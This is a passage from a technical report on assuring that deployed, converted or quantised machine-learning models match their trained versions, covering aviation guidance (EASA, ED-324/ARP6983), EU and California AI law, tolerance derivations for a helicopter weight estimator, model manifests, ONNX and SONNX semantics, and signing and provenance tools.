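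On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). Issue 02 already covered conventional neural networks that assist a pilot.

Industry is writing its own standard for AI in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. It is the main document of a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. If regulators recognise it, applicants could use it to demonstrate compliance, much as they use DO-178 for conventional software.

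The standard is late. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from August 2025, gave a publication target of June 2026. At that time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot, and a EUROCAE consultation had just opened. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* moved the target to the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a committee meeting on 7 December. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow by mid-2027. The delay also affects the regulation, because EASA's notice of November 2025 already refers to the draft.

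The August 2025 draft limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment, and to assurance levels no higher than C. Aviation assigns level A to software and hardware whose failure could be catastrophic, and lower levels where failure would be less serious, so the standard would not cover the functions on which an aircraft depends most. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA, similarly, will initially accept no machine-learning components at those levels.

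The draft broadly agrees with EASA about the link. Before engineers hand the model over to the ordinary software and hardware processes, they must make sure that moving the trained model to the real architecture preserves its performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the ordinary processes cannot establish this on their own because they verify each item, such as a program or a circuit, against its own requirements. A model may be split across several items, and even if each item is correct, the combination may not behave like the trained model. Engineers therefore have to assess whether the two match after integrating the items. The committee drew on work from other fields, including UL 4600, a standard for autonomous road vehicles.

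Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers work rather than on the deployed artefact. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. An applicant who did this fully would rely much less on evidence about the trained model. EASA also asks for tests of the deployed version, so the agencies differ only in degree, but the difference affects how a company should spend its effort. Until the agencies agree, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to design components that can meet whichever agency's requirement is stricter.

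The FAA has so far worked case by case. Its first example came from Collins Aerospace, which used a compact neural network to replace a slow algorithm that suggests cruising altitudes. The function only advises the pilot, so it needed just level D. The agency and the company agreed in writing on what evidence would be acceptable. Their agreement gives later applicants a precedent for a small advisory model, but hardly one for a camera system that helps to land an aircraft.

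### What the law requires for other AI systems

Outside aviation, the law is less specific about conversion and compilation. The EU AI Act comes closest in its rules for high-risk systems, such as some used to select job applicants. The provider's technical documentation must state the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software or firmware, and the hardware the system should run on. The provider must also keep dated and signed test reports. A reviewer can often use these records to check whether the tested version is the one the customer uses, but the Act does not require a comparison between a trained model and its converted form.

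A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that assessed an 8-bit version in advance can therefore switch to it later without a new assessment. The switch is a substantial modification if the provider never considered quantisation and it pushes accuracy below what the Act requires.

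For general-purpose models, the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results. The documentation must cover at least the architecture, the number of parameters, the release date and the tools or infrastructure that other companies need to build the model into their products. Providers must also tell those companies which software versions are relevant. The required items do not include the number format of the weights, the batch size or the sampling settings, so a provider can complete every item without stating whether the evaluated and served models used the same precision.

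Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public or society. The Act requires an evaluation of "the model" but does not specify whether to test the snapshot from training or the deployed version.

The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help demonstrate compliance, goes somewhat further. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories describe the model versions they make available and how these differ in their risks and safeguards. They also update their report when a change seriously undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power at inference. Quantisation or a new compiler would also require an update if it had this effect, but a provider can find out only by comparing the versions,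 and the Code does not spell out the checks needed to do so.

Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model may also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Quantising a finished model normally takes a tiny fraction of that, so a hosting company that compresses an open-weight model and serves it to the public would usually not have a provider's duties, even if the compression weakened the model's refusals.

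California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law leaves substantial modification undefined and requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report. A developer's criteria could cover changes to the serving software, but SB 53 does not require this, and the report does not have to state the number format or the serving set-up.

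| Text | Force | What it asks for about the deployed version | What a change triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, applied project by project | A record of each transformation, preserved properties within tolerances, and new tests | A new platform reopens IMP-01 to IMP-11 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft standard | Performance that survives the move to the real architecture | Not settled until publication |
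| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law | System and software versions, intended hardware and test reports | A new assessment after a substantial modification |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law | Current documentation and evaluation results, with no stated number format | Updated documentation |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | A description of available versions and their differences in risk | An updated report if the change undermines the safety reasoning |
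| California's SB 53 | Law | A transparency report, with no stated number format | A new report after a substantial modification, which large developers define for themselves |

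## Choosing how closely the deployed version must match

EASA wants applicants to set tolerances for the difference between a trained model and its deployed version, but it gives no figures, and the AI laws do not require tolerances. Developers therefore have to decide how close a match their safety argument needs. A closer match lets them reuse more of their earlier evidence but usually takes more engineering.

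### Four options, from strictest to loosest

Bit-for-bit equality means both versions give exactly the same output numbers for the same inputs. If this holds for every input, all evidence about the trained model's outputs applies to the deployed version, even for properties nobody thought to list. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) took this to be the aim of the draft aviation standard, under which the target should exactly reproduce the model's execution in the training framework.

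Exact equality is realistic for some small models. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a later redesign of the helicopter weight estimator by the same team, who required the deployed version to match the trained model bit for bit. They made nine builds for two embedded processors, using several compilers and either 32-bit floating-point numbers or 16-bit integers. Eight builds matched the trained model on every test sample. The ninth did not, because its compiler used fused multiply-add instructions, which changed the rounding. Its outputs matched once the team switched the compiler to a stricter mode that disables those instructions. The team then applied the trained model's accuracy scores to the deployed version without measuring them again.

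The result has two weak points. The paper does not state what the team compared the integer builds with, and a 16-bit integer model would not normally reproduce a 32-bit floating-point one exactly. The test set also had only 2,110 samples, so the match could still fail on other inputs. The team replaced functions that need exponentials with simple cut-offs at 0 and 1 for speed and to keep values in range, which also removed a common source of mismatch. Exact replication quickly becomes harder for models that nobody can redesign like this. Valot and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier attempt that took a lot of effort because so many components affect how the trained model runs.

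The next option is to accept a deployed version whose outputs match the trained model's within a tolerance. Evidence about the trained model then carries over only for properties where someone has worked out how far the outputs can differ before the property no longer holds. That takes some mathematics, but comparing the outputs is easy because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Property preservation is looser still, allowing the outputs to differ by any amount as long as the deployed version meets every requirement that the trained model met. Checking this directly takes labelled data (inputs with known true answers), and the result covers only the requirements that have been listed. Gariel and colleagues warn that no single statistic fully describes a model's performance. For a system that detects other aircraft, they would add limits for particular situations, such as a limit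 on the rate of missed detections when another aircraft is very close.

With fresh verification, developers test the deployed version from scratch and need no traceability link for the properties they test. Claims about rare failures need far more data than simple claims, for which a modest amount can be enough. For the redesigned estimator, Valot and colleagues calculated that they needed about 1,811 labelled samples to be 99% confident that the measured average error was within 5% of the true one.

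### Turning an accuracy limit into a tolerance

The 2025 paper by Valot and colleagues combines two of these options. Its aim is property preservation, and a tolerance is the means of showing it. For an input x, let f(x) be the true answer (the ground truth), f₁(x) the trained model's output and f₂(x) the deployed version's output. The method has four steps:

1. The designer lists every metric M used to verify the trained model, such as the average error, and the limit R for each.
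2. For a tolerance e, an engineer works out the budget g, which is the most that M can worsen if no output changes by more than e.
3. The data scientists check that the trained model beats the limit by at least the budget, so that M(f, f₁) ≤ R − g.
4. The implementation team checks that |f₂(x) − f₁(x)| ≤ e for every input it compares.

If both checks succeed, M(f, f₂) ≤ R on those inputs, so the deployed version meets the requirement too. For metrics where higher is better, the trained model must score at least R + g. The implementation team receives a model description and a value for e. It does not need to know the metrics, and it can run the comparison on unlabelled inputs.

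The simplest case is a limit on the largest error. The deployed version's error on any input is

f₂(x) − f(x) = [f₁(x) − f(x)] + [f₂(x) − f₁(x)].

The size of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the sizes, so

|f₂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f₁(x) − f(x)| + e.

This holds for every input, so the largest error can grow by at most e, and g = e. The weight estimator's largest error was 0.55 against a limit of 1.0, which leaves a tolerance of 0.45. (The paper gives 0.44, presumably from unrounded figures.) If a trained model's largest error equalled its limit, the tolerance would be zero, and the deployed version would have to reproduce the model exactly.

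For the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors, an engineer averages the same inequality over all n samples:

(1/n) Σ|f₂(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| ≤ (1/n) Σ|f₁(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| + e.

The budget is again e. The estimator had a mean absolute error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, so the tolerance is 0.017. An engineer repeats this calculation for every metric and uses the smallest tolerance. Of the estimator's eight metrics, R² gave the smallest, 0.008, because the trained model scored 0.841 and needed at least 0.83.

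### An error in the squared-error budgets

R² depends on the mean squared error, and here the published formula is too generous. Write δ for the trained model's error on a sample and ε for the difference that deployment adds. The deployed version's squared error is

(δ + ε)² = δ² + ε² + 2εδ.

The mean squared error therefore grows by the average of ε² plus twice the average of εδ. The average of ε² is at most e². For the second term, Valot and colleagues use 2e × |bias|, where the bias is the average of the signed δ, so positive and negative errors cancel.

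That limit is valid if deployment shifts every output by the same amount in the same direction, but rounding does not normally behave like that. If the differences can vary in sign, the worst case is that each one pushes its output further from the truth. Then εδ equals e|δ| on every sample, and its average is e times the mean absolute error (MAE). The correct budget is

g = e² + 2e × MAE.

Suppose the trained model's errors on two samples are +0.1 and −0.1, so the bias is 0 and the mean squared error is 0.01. Deployment adds +0.01 and −0.01, which makes the errors +0.11 and −0.11 and raises the mean squared error by 0.0021, to 0.0121. The published formula allows for an increase of only 0.0001, while the corrected one gives exactly 0.0021.

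R² equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by V, the variance of the true values, so its budget is (e² + 2e × MAE)/V. The paper does not print V, but the trained model's mean squared error of 0.005 and R² of 0.841 imply that V is 0.005/0.159, or about 0.0314. The R² margin is 0.841 − 0.83 = 0.011. The tolerance is then the solution of

e² + 2(0.053)e = 0.011 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.000346,

which is e ≈ 0.0032. Replacing 0.053 with the bias of 0.017 gives 0.0082, in agreement with the published tolerance of 0.008.

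| Version of the weight estimator | Largest difference from the trained model | Published tolerance, 0.008 | Corrected tolerance, about 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit code on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Pass | Pass |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Pass | Pass |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Pass | Pass |
| FP16 | 0.003 | Pass | Borderline |
| BF16 | 0.02 | Fail | Fail |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | Fail | Fail |
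| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | Fail | Fail |

The correction matters only for FP16. Because the paper rounds its figures, the corrected tolerance could be anywhere between about 0.0029 and 0.0035, and FP16's largest difference could be above or below it. The tolerance therefore no longer proves that FP16 is acceptable. However, FP16 would break the R² requirement only if all 4,288 differences were close to the maximum and moved the outputs away from the true values, which is very unlikely. The team could check whether FP16 meets the requirement by calculating R² from its outputs and the true values.

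The paper also reports a second model, which estimates loads on an aircraft, with 2,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.015. The paper marks the BF16 and 14-bit integer versions as failures, but their largest differences were 0.01, so both should have passed by its criterion. The corrected formula lowers the tolerance to about 0.0034, under which both versions fail.

The paper's tolerance of 0.009 for the mean absolute percentage error is a fraction of the trained model's output, whereas the other tolerances are absolute. For an output of 0.5, it allows a difference of 0.0045. An engineer who compares 0.009 directly with the absolute tolerance of 0.008 could pick the wrong metric as the strictest.

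### What determines the size of the difference

How far two versions differ depends partly on how much of the calculation they share. Valot and colleagues define four semantic levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

- SL0 is the mathematics: which operations the model performs, as if computers could handle exact real numbers.
- SL1 adds the number format and what happens when a result does not fit. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so the specification has to define the result of 127 + 1.
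- SL2 adds the order of all the additions and multiplications, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential.
- SL3 adds the hardware: which unit performs each operation, how it rounds and where it keeps intermediate values. Some processors hold more digits in their registers than in memory, so a compiler that runs out of registers and moves a value to memory also rounds it.

Two versions that match at SL3 give identical outputs. Matching at a lower level allows larger differences, so the trained model needs a wider margin. A team can therefore work on either a more exact implementation or a more accurate model. The PowerPC code for the 2025 estimator did not have to match at SL3, because its rounding differences used up almost none of the margin.

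A mismatch at SL0 means that the two versions compute different functions. Gauffriau and colleagues found one in max pooling, an operation that keeps the largest value in each small window of an image. When the windows do not fit the image exactly, Keras can add padding on the right and at the bottom only, while PyTorch adds it equally on opposite sides. For example, if a row contains the values 3, 4 and 1 and the windows are two values wide, Keras groups them as (3, 4) and (1, padding) and returns 4 and 1. PyTorch, with one value of padding on each side, groups them as (padding, 3) and (4, 1) and returns 3 and 4.

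The size of such an error depends on the image, and a test set of smooth images might hardly show it. Engineers should correct the operation, here by adding a separate padding layer, instead of relying on the tolerance to cover the error. The exchange format may not help them notice it, since Valot and colleagues find that ONNX's definitions of some operations lack critical details even at SL0. ONNX also falls short of SL1 because it records number formats but not what happens when a value is out of range.

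### What 4,288 clean samples show

The PowerPC version stayed within the tolerance on all 4,288 test samples, but the aircraft will meet inputs that are not among them. If the version exceeds the tolerance on a fraction p of all inputs, the chance of seeing no exceedance in 4,288 independent samples is (1 − p)⁴²⁸⁸, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0007. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the version exceeds the tolerance on fewer than 0.07% of inputs. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples. The same reasoning applies to the eight exact matches on 2,110 samples, where up to 0.14% of inputs could still produce a mismatch.

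Whether 0.07% is good enough depends on the requirement. If outputs and true values both lie between 0 and 1, exceedances on 0.07% of inputs can add at most about 0.0007 to the mean absolute error, much less than the estimator's margin of 0.017. They could also add up to 0.0007 to the mean squared error, about twice the margin under the R² requirement. If the requirement limits the largest error, a rate of 0.07% can't ensure that it is met, because one bad input can exceed the limit.

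According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA's special condition for vertical take-off aircraft allows minor failures once in a thousand flight hours, but catastrophic failures in its most demanding category only once in a billion. If a model made one prediction an hour and any exceedance could be catastrophic, the team would need about three billion samples with no exceedance. Sampling alone cannot realistically support such a claim, so the team would need an argument from the design or a formal proof that the two versions agree.

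The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the samples. Consecutive recordings from one flight resemble each other, so 4,288 samples from 400 flights might carry little more information than 400 independent samples. In that case the limit would be closer to 0.75%. To keep the second assumption true in service, a team can use the monitoring that EASA already asks for, which checks that inputs stay within the specified range and distribution.

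Teams can improve on these numbers with fairly little effort because the comparison needs no labels. They can run both versions on recorded flights where the helicopter's true weight is unknown, and on artificial inputs near the edges of the permitted range. Valot and colleagues suggest that the model description should state both the tolerance and the acceptable probability of exceeding it. They add that verifying this may require samples chosen for the purpose.

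### Choosing by severity and spare margin

Aviation already requires more evidence where a failure could do more harm. Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, summarise the practice for conventional software. At level A, the strictest, developers trace requirements to the executable program. At levels B and C they trace them to the source code, and at level D tests are enough. In the draft machine-learning standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, the safety effect likewise determines the objectives and the evidence needed.

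The choice depends on the margin as well as severity, because a wide margin makes a loose match safer. The margin should also allow for chance in the original test. Valot and colleagues estimated this for the redesigned estimator by bootstrapping, in which they drew 10,000 new sets of samples at random from the test results and recalculated the scores each time. The measured R² was 0.849, but they could be 99% confident only that the true value was above 0.828, a gap of 0.021. The 2025 estimator had a margin of only 0.011. It had about twice as many test samples, which would reduce a similar gap to about 0.015. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the 2025 estimator may have had no margin to spare even before conversion.

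A team can turn the remaining margin into a tolerance, run a trial conversion and see how much of the tolerance the largest difference uses. The following rule combines the result with the severity of a failure:

| Worst effect of a failure | Trial difference is at most a tenth of the tolerance | Difference is larger, or nobody can derive a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience or slightly more work | Accept the match within the tolerance | Measure every listed property on the deployed version |
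| Injury or much smaller safety margins | Accept the match, but also measure the critical properties on the target | Require bit-for-bit equality or verify afresh |
| Death | Require bit-for-bit equality, supported by the design as well as by tests, and verify the critical properties afresh | Redesign to gain margin, then verify afresh |

The factor of ten is a judgement and does not come from any standard. It leaves room for inputs that the trial missed and for small mistakes in the budget, such as the one in the R² formula. Rounding in the 32-bit version of the 2025 estimator used less than a thousandth of the tolerance. Under this rule, an advisory display could therefore use that version without further accuracy tests if its margin remained after allowing for chance. FP16 and BF16 would both need direct measurement.

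Saving effort can justify a stricter choice than the rule demands. The redesigned estimator has to meet level C, and its average error was 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3%. A tolerance would probably have been enough, but the team could achieve exact equality and so didn't have to derive a budget for each metric.

### Classifiers and object detectors

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so the effect of a small change depends on how close the scores are. If the top two scores are 2.00 and 1.99, a change of 0.01 in each can reverse their order. If they are 5 and 1, a change of 1 in each cannot. In general, when each score can move by up to e, the decision is certain to stay the same only if the gap between the top two is larger than 2e.

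An engineer can use this to derive a tolerance from an accuracy requirement. Suppose a classifier gets 930 of 1,000 test images right and needs 920, so it can lose ten. The engineer sorts the 930 correct answers by the gap between the top score and the runner-up. If the eleventh-smallest gap is 0.08, any tolerance below 0.04 can reverse at most ten correct answers. Valot and colleagues do much the same with a lookup table. They calculate the worst possible accuracy for each of a range of tolerances, then choose the largest tolerance that still meets the requirement. The resulting tolerance depends on how many test images lie near a decision boundary, so it does not apply to another classifier or to a different mix of images.

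Object detectors add a complication because they also draw a box around each object. A detection usually counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap enough, and a common threshold is 50%. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box of 75 × 75 pixels sits inside a true box of 100 × 100 and shares one corner with it, the overlap is 56% and the detection counts. If deployment shortens each side of the predicted box by five pixels, the overlap drops to 49% and the detection counts as a miss. For a distant aircraft with a true box of 20 × 20 and a predicted box of 15 × 15, shortening each side by one pixel has the same effect. A five-pixel tolerance based on large objects would therefore be too loose for small ones.

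Accuracy can also hide changes in individual decisions. It stays the same if deployment makes 20 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers correct, even though 40 decisions have changed. For classifiers, it is therefore best to replace a numerical tolerance with a limit on the rate of changed decisions, and to set a separate, stricter limit on dangerous changes such as "obstacle" becoming "clear". By the same sampling calculation, if three of 4,288 decisions change in the dangerous direction, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.18%.

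### Generated text

A numerical tolerance is even harder to use for generated text, because one changed token can alter the rest of the answer, and the new answer may be just as good or much worse. One alternative is to give both versions the same preceding text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token, so that an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons.

The total variation distance summarises such a comparison. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the trained model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the deployed version gives them 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, the distance is (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.02. The probability of any statement about the next token therefore differs by at most 0.02 between the versions.

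The distances can add up over a whole response. If the distance is at most d at every step, the probability of any outcome after T tokens can change by at most T × d. With d = 0.00001 and 500 tokens, that limit is half a percentage point. With d = 0.02, the limit is 10, which rules nothing out because no probability can change by more than 1. Even the half-point limit is too loose for rare outcomes, since it would allow a dangerous answer to go from one response in a million to one in 200.

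Developers therefore also need to compare outcomes, such as whether each response refuses a harmful request. Because outputs are random, outcomes can differ even between two runs of the same model. If the trained model refuses a certain kind of request 95% of the time, two runs of it will disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of prompts, so a changed-decision rate of 9.5% between the trained and deployed versions would not indicate a difference. Developers should first compare the trained model with itself, as Moonshot AI did when it set its threshold for tool calls.

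The direction of the changes is often more informative than their number. Chance alone would produce roughly as many changes from refusal to compliance as from compliance to refusal. If 60 of 1,000 prompts change from refusal to compliance and 20 change the other way, the deployed version refuses four percentage points less often, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. A limit on this net change, set before the test, serves roughly the same purpose for a language model as the tolerance of 0.003 does for the weight estimator.

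## Recording the steps from training to release

A tolerance test compares two particular files, so anyone who relies on the result has to know which two. Developers can record this in a manifest, which lists every artefact between the training run and the shipped build, along with the step that turned each one into the next. Someone who has never worked on the project should be able to follow the manifest and repeat every step.

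### What to write down

A manifest should identify:

- the snapshot that came out of training, by its hash, and the architecture that the weights belong to
- the code and constants that prepare the input and interpret the output
- the test data, also by hash
- every transformation, including manual edits, with the tool, its version and its settings
- the calibration data, if a step quantised the model
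- the compiler, its flags and the target hardware
- the serving settings, such as a language model's temperature or a detector's threshold
- who approved each step, and which test results they relied on

The constants around a model are easy to overlook. In the redesigned helicopter weight estimator, the network returns a number y′ between 0 and 1, which Valot and colleagues convert to kilograms:

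y = (MTOW − OEW) × y′ + OEW.

OEW is the helicopter's operational empty weight, and MTOW is its maximum take-off weight. If these are 2,000 kg and 4,000 kg, a network output of 0.5 means 3,000 kg. If someone installs the constants for a heavier variant with an MTOW of 4,400 kg, the same output means 3,200 kg, although the network's hash has not changed.

Manual edits matter because exported models rarely work in the next tool unchanged. In their 2025 experiments, Valot and colleagues always had to adjust the exported file to suit their code generators. They gave each build a label, such as "lstm-legacy-FP32-scade-t1042", that identified the model, exporter, number format, code generator and environment. The last part covers the processor, compiler and compiler settings together, so two builds with different compiler settings could share a label. But their labels for the redesigned estimator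 include the strict compiler mode that its ninth build needed for an exact match.

### A manifest for one model

Suppose a company trains a model to detect people in front of a warehouse truck. It exports the trained model to ONNX, then uses the chip maker's compiler to quantise and compile it in one run. The manifest has an entry for each of the three artefacts:

| | Snapshot | Model description | Shipped build |
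|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Training | Export | Quantisation and compilation |
| Input hash | 3d90 (data), 81fe (code) | 7c1e | b40a |
| Output hash | 7c1e | b40a | e952 |
| File name | detector.pt | detector.onnx | detector.bin |
| Tool | Training framework 2.9 | Exporter 2.9 | Compiler 5.2 |
| Settings | Random seed 17, 48,000 steps | Operator set 20, dropout off | 8-bit integers, fused multiply-add off |
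| Other inputs | Initial weights, 0c6b | None | 500 calibration images, 59ac |
| Runs on | Eight-GPU server | Desktop computer | Truck computer, revision C |
| Input and output processing | 20f7 | 20f7 | 20f7 |
| People detected in test set a6b2 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Approved by | Training lead | Conversion engineer | Safety manager |

The table shortens each 64-character SHA-256 hash to four characters. File 20f7 holds the image scaling, the order of the colours and the detection threshold. The architecture is part of the training code, 81fe.

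A reviewer starts by hashing the file installed on the truck. She gets e952 and finds the entry with that output. The entry's input is b40a, which is the output of the export step. The export step's input is 7c1e, the snapshot in the training team's test reports, so she now knows which steps turned the tested snapshot into the installed file.

The check on the installed file can be automatic. On the helicopter, Valot and colleagues compute a checksum of the weights before packaging them for the flight computer, which verifies the checksum at power-on, before the model runs. Packaging can change the file's hash without changing the values of the weights, because some embedded processors store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from the training computer, and the packaging step may have to reverse them. The manifest therefore needs the hashes from before and after packaging.

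Training is usually the hardest step to repeat. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, trained a runway detector with PyTorch in its deterministic mode and saved the code, software dependencies and hardware configuration for every session. They also list the initial weights, the random seeds and the split between training and validation data among the records for a repeatable run. A team that cannot repeat its training run exactly can still trace the deployed version to the original snapshot, as long as that snapshot survives.

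### An unrecorded re-export

A month later, a compiler update no longer accepts the detector's resizing operation. An engineer exports the snapshot again with an older operator set, in which resizing works slightly differently. She saves the result under the old name, detector.onnx, compiles it and ships the build, but doesn't record the new export. If the build software writes its own entries, the manifest now contains:

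| Step | Input hash | Output hash |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3d90, 81fe | 7c1e |
| Export | 7c1e | b40a |
| Quantisation and compilation | d713 | 4fa8 |

The reviewer traces the new build, 4fa8, to d713 but finds no recorded step that produced d713, so the test reports on the snapshot no longer support any claim about this build. She would have missed the gap if the manifest had listed only file names, because both exports share a file name.

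The gap is much harder to find if the engineer fills in the entry by hand and copies b40a from the previous release, because the chain then looks complete. To expose the error, someone would have to compile b40a again with the recorded settings and see that the result is not 4fa8. This check works only if the compiler produces the same file every time, and some compilers write the date into their output. It is therefore best to have the build software hash the file it reads, and to remove dates from the output.

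A build may be sound even if its record has a gap. If the engineer can repeat the second export and get d713 again, the team can add the missing entry and compare the new description's outputs with the snapshot's. Otherwise, the team should treat 4fa8 as an untested model.

### The model description as a bridge

The second artefact, detector.onnx, is the model description, which the training team hands to the implementation team. It can leave out details that affect only training, such as the learning rate.

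An ONNX file records the graph of operations, the weights, the dimensions and number format of each array, and the operator set it uses. Each version of an operator set is a snapshot of the operations and their meanings at one point in time, so an operation with the same name can behave differently in two files that use different versions.

The ONNX specification does not cover how a program carries out an operation, and it leaves some results undefined. One example is the Cast operation, which converts numbers from one format to another. Under the version 13 rules in *Cast*, converting the 16-bit integer 200 to an 8-bit signed integer, which goes no higher than 127, gives −56, because the computer discards the higher bits. Converting the floating-point number 200.0 has no defined result, so one program could return 127 and another −56, and both would comply. The current documentation, ONNX's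 *Cast*, lists the result of converting a negative number to one of the 8-bit floating-point formats as "Unspecified".

These gaps also affect formal proofs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a language for stating the properties that a verification tool should prove about a network. They point out that ONNX has no formal semantics, so there is no mathematically exact definition of what an ONNX file computes. They want users to record the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions for every proof, which people sometimes neglect to do.

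By design, a VNN-LIB file does not name a particular ONNX model, and the user pairs the two when starting the verification tool. A manifest therefore needs the hashes of both files to show which model a proof is about. Before version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, users who wanted to verify a property involving several networks had to merge the networks into one ONNX file, so the proof applied to a file that nobody deployed.

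In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues preferred NNEF to ONNX. NNEF describes the operations in a readable text file and keeps the weights separate, which helps a person trace the generated code back to the exported model. The padding of every operation is also explicit. Valot and colleagues chose ONNX because more training frameworks support it.

Valot and colleagues considered ONNX and similar formats unsuitable for long-term support of the weights on board the helicopter. They store the weights as plain arrays of numbers, and a separate document specifies the dimensions and permitted ranges. Aviation rules let them manage the weights file separately from the program, so they can retrain the model without changing the code. Retraining therefore changes the hash of the weights but not the hash of the code.

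### What SONNX has delivered

In 2024, a working group formed to define the exact meaning of a subset of ONNX for safety-related uses. Airbus and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry lead its project, SONNX (Safe ONNX). By 2026, the group had produced parts of the definition but not a finished standard.

The most concrete result is SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public collection of operations such as addition and the sigmoid function. Each operation has a description in words, formulas and examples, with explicit restrictions on its inputs. It also has a formal specification in Why3 (a program-verification tool), C code, and a proof that the code implements the specification. Replaying the proofs requires particular versions of Why3 and its solvers, so these tools belong in the manifest too.

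A second line of work deals with whole models. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes a proof by members of the group that their method of running an ONNX graph is deterministic and gives the result the specification requires. Engineers can use the verified code as a reference by running the same inputs through it and a faster implementation, then investigating any difference that rounding cannot explain.

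Much work remains on the profile. ONNX had 193 operations when *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counted them, although a profile need not cover them all. An internship notice from IRT Saint Exupéry, *Élaboration d’un environnement de simulation d’applications LET distribuées* (2025), sought someone to specify more operations between March and August 2026. Roy and colleagues note that the group had not announced a release date for the profile as of 2026. DATE's *Performance first, trust later?* presents Aidge, an open-source deployment tool, as an early adopter of the profile.

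Engineers disagree about whether the approach is practical. Valot, who has co-written a paper on SONNX, objects with colleagues that it adds a format few machine-learning developers use, and that its strict definitions rule out optimisations for particular hardware. In *SONNX*, Jenn describes the aim as meeting industrial safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard. If the group succeeds, the first objection will be much weaker. The objection about optimisation will still apply wherever the profile fixes the order of calculations, because making code faster often requires changing that order.

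### Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials

Anyone who can edit a manifest can replace d713 with b40a. A digital signature makes this change detectable. The signer hashes the manifest and uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the manifest has not changed since someone with the private key signed it.

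A language model usually consists of many files, including the tokenizer and several files of weights. OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, so a recipient can detect a swapped tokenizer as well as altered weights. It can use Sigstore, a signing service, so developers don't need to protect a permanent key. Sigstore checks the signer's identity, such as an email account or an automated build job, issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and records the signature in a public log. The ONNX project signs its own software releases this way and publishes their SHA-256 checksums, so a developer can confirm that a copy is genuine, though not that it is free of bugs.

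Provenance records describe how a file was made. In-toto provides a format for signed statements that identify a file by its hash and add information such as the inputs and commands that produced it. A project's owner can also specify which steps are required, who may perform them and where each input must come from. If a rule had required the compiler's input to come from a recorded export, an in-toto check would have rejected build 4fa8, as long as the compilation record contained the true hash.

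SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a recipient can trust a build's provenance. Level 1 requires a provenance record, and at level 2 the build service signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the people who define the builds, which makes forgery much harder. But level 3 does not guarantee a complete list of inputs, so the calibration images could be missing from the record.

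An AI bill of materials lists a system's components, such as models, data sets and software libraries, with their versions and suppliers. The two main formats are SPDX, which added profiles for AI and data sets in version 3.0, and CycloneDX, which has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5. If a library turns out to have a fault, a company can search its bills of materials for every affected product. The list shows only what the supplier has declared, so it may be incomplete.

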